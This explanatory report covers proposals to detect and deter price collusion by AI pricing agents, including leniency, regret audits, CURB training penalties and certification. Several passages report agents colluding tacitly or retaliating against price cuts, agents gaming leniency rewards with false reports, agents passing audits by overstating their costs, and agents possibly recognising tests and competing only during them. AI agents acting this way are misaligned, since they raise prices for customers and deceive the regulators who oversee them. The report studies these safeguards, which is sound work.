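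In a design Banerjee proposed in 2023, the marketplace guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, without requiring a confession. It pays only if the other sellers then cut their prices to punish that seller. Suppose Birch drops its price to $800 and earns $24,000 that week, and Alder follows a week later. Each now earns $12,000 a week, so the marketplace pays Birch $8,000 a week to bring it back to the guaranteed $20,000. Because neither firm has to fear punishment, both should cut their prices immediately, and in theory the marketplace would never have to pay.

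But Alder would also drop to $800 if it were competing, because it sells nothing at $1,000. The marketplace could therefore be subsidising an ordinary price war. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, or file false reports against competitors. Checking those reports could cost more than the scheme is worth.

Leniency seems better suited to explicit deals than to tacit collusion, where Idowu and colleagues expect it to work particularly well. An agent that made an explicit deal can hand over a contract or a message that an investigator can check. An agent that has merely learned to charge a high price may have nothing to confess and, as they point out, may not represent its conduct as collusion at all.

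### Punishing something that its owner can copy

A fine deters a firm partly because the firm can't easily change its identity. The owner of an AI agent, however, can copy it, erase its memory or replace it. In an example from Idowu and colleagues, a developer responds to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", which is almost identical. A marketplace can take away an agent's tools or exclude it for a month, but neither penalty has much effect if the owner can enter a replacement the next day.

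Penalties can still change an agent's behaviour. A program that is still learning will charge less if high prices bring it lower rewards. For a language model that has finished training, a fine is only a number in its instructions, which may or may not affect what it does. In either case, the owner chooses the agent and keeps the profit, so a penalty deters collusion only if the owner has to pay it.

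Rewards for reporting have to reach the agent's owner too. If Alder's agent reports the price floor and Alder still has to pay the fine, Alder will install an agent that doesn't report. The immunity should therefore go to Alder, on the terms that apply to firms. The agent would help mainly by reporting quickly. If it immediately forwards a competitor's offer about prices to the authorities, the time of that report could secure Alder's place in the leniency queue.

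The race to confess might work differently if both firms used copies of the same model, because the copies would probably either both report or both stay silent.

### Auditing regret

If Birch charges $1,000, Alder can earn more by charging $800, so Alder passes up money if it keeps its price at $1,000. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test for this. For each price a seller charged, the auditor takes all the periods in which it charged that price and calculates the most it could have gained by switching to one other price in those periods, with rivals' prices unchanged. The sum of these gains, divided by the total number of periods, is the seller's calibrated regret. A seller that competes well should have little regret once it has had time to learn.

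If both firms in the bicycle market charge $1,000, Alder's regret is $4,000 a week. If both charge $800, its regret is zero, because it would have sold nothing at $1,000. But the result depends on what the auditor believes a bicycle costs to make. The table shows this for a week in which both firms charge $1,000.

| Assumed cost | Alder's profit at $1,000 | Its profit at $800 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
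| $600 (true cost) | $20,000 | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| $650 | $17,500 | $18,000 | $500 |
| $700 | $15,000 | $12,000 | 0 |

Alder would pass if it could persuade the auditor that its costs were about 10% higher than they are. The auditor can make this harder by considering more prices. At $990, Alder would have sold 101 bicycles and earned $29,290 even if its cost were $700, so its regret would be more than $14,000. This works because the shops always buy from the cheaper firm. Where customers care about more than price, a small price cut wins fewer of them, so a false cost is more convincing.

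Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness in a simulation of two sellers that used Q-learning programs to set prices. With amounts scaled so that buyers would pay at most $100, the sellers had costs of $10 and $20. The programs usually settled on prices of $60 and $65, compared with $50 and $55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The seller with the $10 cost had an estimated regret of about $1.20 per round, but only $0.30 when its cost was assumed to be $30. At that assumed cost, it would have passed a test with a limit of $0.60. Hartline and colleagues therefore want regulators to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

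A simpler measure of regret, which compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price, would miss some collusion. Suppose a rival charges everyone $66, and the seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much, so it charges them $30 and everyone else $66. The seller would not have earned more from any single price. But it would have earned more by charging $60 whenever it charged $66, and calibrated regret measures that missed profit.

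Testing both sellers also helps in the case Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, in which one seller's random prices led a learning rival to keep its own price high. The learning seller might pass the test, but Hartline and colleagues point out that the seller using random prices would fail it.

The auditor doesn't need a seller's code, but does need to know how many units the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller can show this by sometimes choosing a price at random and recording the odds. If it charges $800 in one week out of 20, the auditor multiplies those weeks' sales by 20 and averages them over all the weeks. The 2024 version required every price to have some chance of being chosen. If there are ten prices and each has to come up at least 1% of the time, a seller could spend 9% of its time on prices it considers wrong. The 2025 version lets sellers leave prices out,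 but assumes they would have sold as many units at an untested price as at the next lower price they tested.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The 2025 simulation ran for a million rounds, which would take a firm that sets one price a week about 19,000 years. The mathematical guarantee requires even more rounds. With ten prices, a regret limit of 1% of the highest price, and at least a 5% chance for each price in use, about 7 billion rounds are enough to keep the risk of error at 5%. The audit is therefore better suited to large online marketplaces than to bicycle makers.

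The test can also raise false alarms. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that it identifies algorithms that make statistical mistakes as well as those that learn to collude. Hartline and colleagues think this standard is fair to sellers because good algorithms are easy to obtain. But a newcomer that sets low prices to win loyal customers would also fail, since it could have earned more that week by charging more. An authority that wants to protect customers could ignore regret about prices that were too low.

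### Coordination that one seller's records don't show

Tests that examine one bidder at a time can miss coordination between bidders. Suppose two bidders each choose a random bid between $0 and $900. If they choose separately, the higher bid averages $600. If they always choose the same bid, it averages $450, although each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that no test of one bidder's history can detect this if the bidders use a new shared random number in every round. A regret audit can also fail if honest bidders in that market have as much regret as colluding ones.

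Comparing bidders solves part of the problem but creates false alarms. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Many pairs bid so similarly that an auditor who wanted to flag only 5% of honest pairs would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. In a separate experiment, two copies of the same language model had an average correlation of only 0.05 after accounting for public information.

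Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion. They traced 40 bidding identities in the Ethereum auctions to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised a standard measure of market concentration by 247.5%. A commitment service that has records of who owns each agent could make the same count. One owner may lawfully run several bidders, so the count doesn't prove wrongdoing, but an authority could use it to decide where to investigate.

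### Training agents not to punish price cuts

Developers could also try to keep agents from learning to collude. An early example, in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica et al., 2024), is a penalty that reduces a Q-learning program's reward whenever its price is above the market average. The paper measures collusion on an index that is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Without the penalty, the index exceeded 0.7 in the cases tested, and with a large penalty it approached zero. But sellers that all charge the same high price are never above the average, so the penalty mainly discourages a seller from raising its price first. It would also apply to a firm whose product is better and more expensive.

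*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents CURB, a method that penalises retaliation instead. CURB compares how an agent prices after a rival's price cut with how it prices otherwise. Suppose Alder's agent charges $1,000 with a probability of 90% after Birch charges a high price, but only 20% after a price cut, and otherwise charges $800. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.7, and CURB subtracts a multiple of it from the agent's reward. Two agents could still settle on always charging the monopoly price without reacting to each other, so CURB also gives them artificial experiences in which a price cut goes unpunished.

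In the standard market with two sellers, CURB reduced the index from 0.88 to 0.003. The artificial experiences alone did almost nothing, and the penalty alone worked only partly. With three sellers, the penalty had to be stronger. Sivachandran and Paleja also tested two rules that show customers the cheaper seller more prominently, which a marketplace could apply by itself. When agents trained under these rules returned to the ordinary market, their index was 0.07 or 0.04, depending on the rule.

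Like a ban on retaliatory code, CURB could discourage ordinary competition. An agent penalized for reacting to Birch's discount may not match it, and customers would then pay more. Firms would have to install CURB themselves, although it reduces their profits, so the law would probably have to require it. CURB targets collusion that depends on punishment, so it might not help where prices stay high without punishment.

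Retaliation is also hard to recognise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites Epivent and Lambin's finding that Q-learning programs start a price war after a rival raises its price as well as after a cut. This reaction can look like punishment without specifically deterring price cuts. The paper also cites an experiment in which programs returned to competitive prices, on average, when researchers paired them with programs from other training runs. An inspector should therefore test an agent with its usual rival and with agents it did not train with.

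Cartels may be harder to sustain when sellers use different algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) found lasting high prices only when a small number of sellers all used the same version of certain algorithms. When sellers used different ones, prices quickly became competitive. Among Lee's language models, however, a mixture of Gemini and Claude agents colluded more than agents using either model alone.

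### Warnings, damages and a new seller

Garra tested three measures on language models given the instructions most likely to produce high prices. Without any of these measures, the index was 0.57. Warning the agents that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. Subtracting expected damages from their profits, in proportion to their overcharge and their chance of being caught, reduced it to 0.08. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the competitive level of $1.47 reduced the index to −0.37, below the competitive level for the three-seller market.

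Each result comes from only seven runs with one model. To calculate the damages, the regulator also has to know the competitive price, which is much easier to find out in a simulation than in a real market. A public body that wanted to add a third seller would have to run or subsidise a business with real products to sell. But the benefits of entry are familiar from real markets. Idowu and colleagues describe how Free Mobile entered the French market in 2012 as the fourth mobile operator and led the other three to introduce the low-cost brands they had avoided.

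### Certification before use

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue that AI agents that reason in writing should have to pass a behavioural test before making market decisions. They ran a small DeepSeek model in the standard market 20 times, for 300 periods each. The agents started near the competitive price of $1.47 but charged $1.67 on average and captured 44% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Telling them to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90 and lowered their profits. Fines set by a second AI model had little effect.

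Riemer and colleagues then changed the model's internal calculations directly, using patterns they had found in its more competitive and more collusive decisions. Pushing it toward competition lowered the price to $1.49, while pushing it toward collusion raised profits to 78% of the gap. Seven language models that read the agents' written reasoning could not tell which way the researchers had pushed them. Riemer and colleagues conclude that certifiers have to judge an agent by its prices and profits, not by how it explains them.

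They don't offer a finished test, but they set out what one would need:

- Testers keep the questions secret and replace them often.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as known competitive and collusive opponents.
- It has to price sensibly near the competitive level, because an agent with low profits may simply be charging too much.
- The certificate covers one fixed set of instructions and lapses if the firm changes them or retrains the model.

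An agent might recognise the test and compete only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits only in the laboratory. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal calculations, but a firm that uses an AI company's model over the internet may not have access to them. The last requirement would also be expensive for firms that often update their agents. A certificate for a general model would cost less, but would reveal less about how the agent behaves with a particular firm's instructions.

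Riemer and colleagues also want regulators to assume that such agents will collude unless their owners show otherwise. The evidence doesn't support that assumption for every agent. In their own tests, instructions not to collude worked better with GPT-5.4, and other researchers have found models that compete. Riemer and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is hard to sustain and prove, and that AI agents could make it much easier to sustain. Regulators could reasonably start by applying the assumption to agents that set prices in markets with few sellers, where a failure would cost customers most.

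### Who would run the safeguards

Most of these safeguards exist only as proposals or simulations, although some closely resemble methods used in ordinary markets. For example, Hartline and colleagues report that other researchers have applied a related test of competitive bidding to real procurement auctions.

| Safeguard | Who would run it | Use outside simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on enforceable terms | Commitment service | Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts |
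| Limited views for rivals, records for authorities | Commitment service or marketplace | Sealed bids; the airline and RealPage settlements |
| Free exit and protected reports | Commitment service | Protection for firms and employees that report cartels |
| Leniency for agents | Marketplace, with an authority's approval | None known |
| Regret audits | Authority or independent auditor | A related test on procurement auctions |
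| Counting independent bidders | Authority or marketplace | Measured in Ethereum auctions |
| Penalties during training | Developer or the firm using the agent | None known |
| Certification | Independent testing body | None known for pricing agents |

Honest firms would bear much of the cost of these safeguards. Contract filters and protected reports are probably the cheapest, because the service needs to build them only once. Regret audits and certificates require work for each seller, which a large retailer can afford more easily than a small one. If the rules drive small sellers out of the market, collusion could become easier for the sellers that remain.

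### Cartels that use a private system

The safeguards could not prevent every price-fixing bond, because anyone can already write a smart contract without a commitment service's permission. They would stop careless agents and make collusion harder for a determined cartel, which would need to find another source of reliable sales data and someone to settle disputes, and would have to trust both.

An authority could require competitors' agents to register all their contracts with one another. It could then penalise a firm for a secret contract without proving how the contract affected prices. But this would burden every firm that buys parts from a competitor, and a small firm might not know that its agent had signed anything. The authority could limit the duty to large firms in markets with few sellers, where secret contracts are most dangerous.

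### When the service becomes the hub

A shared commitment service could itself help competitors collude. It would hold contracts and sales data from many of them, as RealPage did with landlords' leases. If it offered a standard contract with a suggested minimum price, each firm could accept the suggestion expecting its rivals to do the same, without the firms having to message each other. Reid and colleagues' plan to collect monitoring data from many organisations' agents would increase this risk, particularly if the marketplace operator also sells products there.

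The service should charge a flat fee instead of a share of sales, so that it doesn't profit from higher prices. It should not sell pricing software or recommend commercial terms. Idowu and colleagues also advise keeping the people who improve agents' performance away from the rules for detecting collusion. Staff who can read competing firms' records should have no part in those firms' business, and the service should log every time someone opens a record.

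Several competing services would reduce the damage any one of them could do. But a cartel could then divide its contracts among them, so that no service had records of the whole arrangement. To counter this, the services could keep their records in a common format and let an authority search all the records with a single legal order, without giving one another access.
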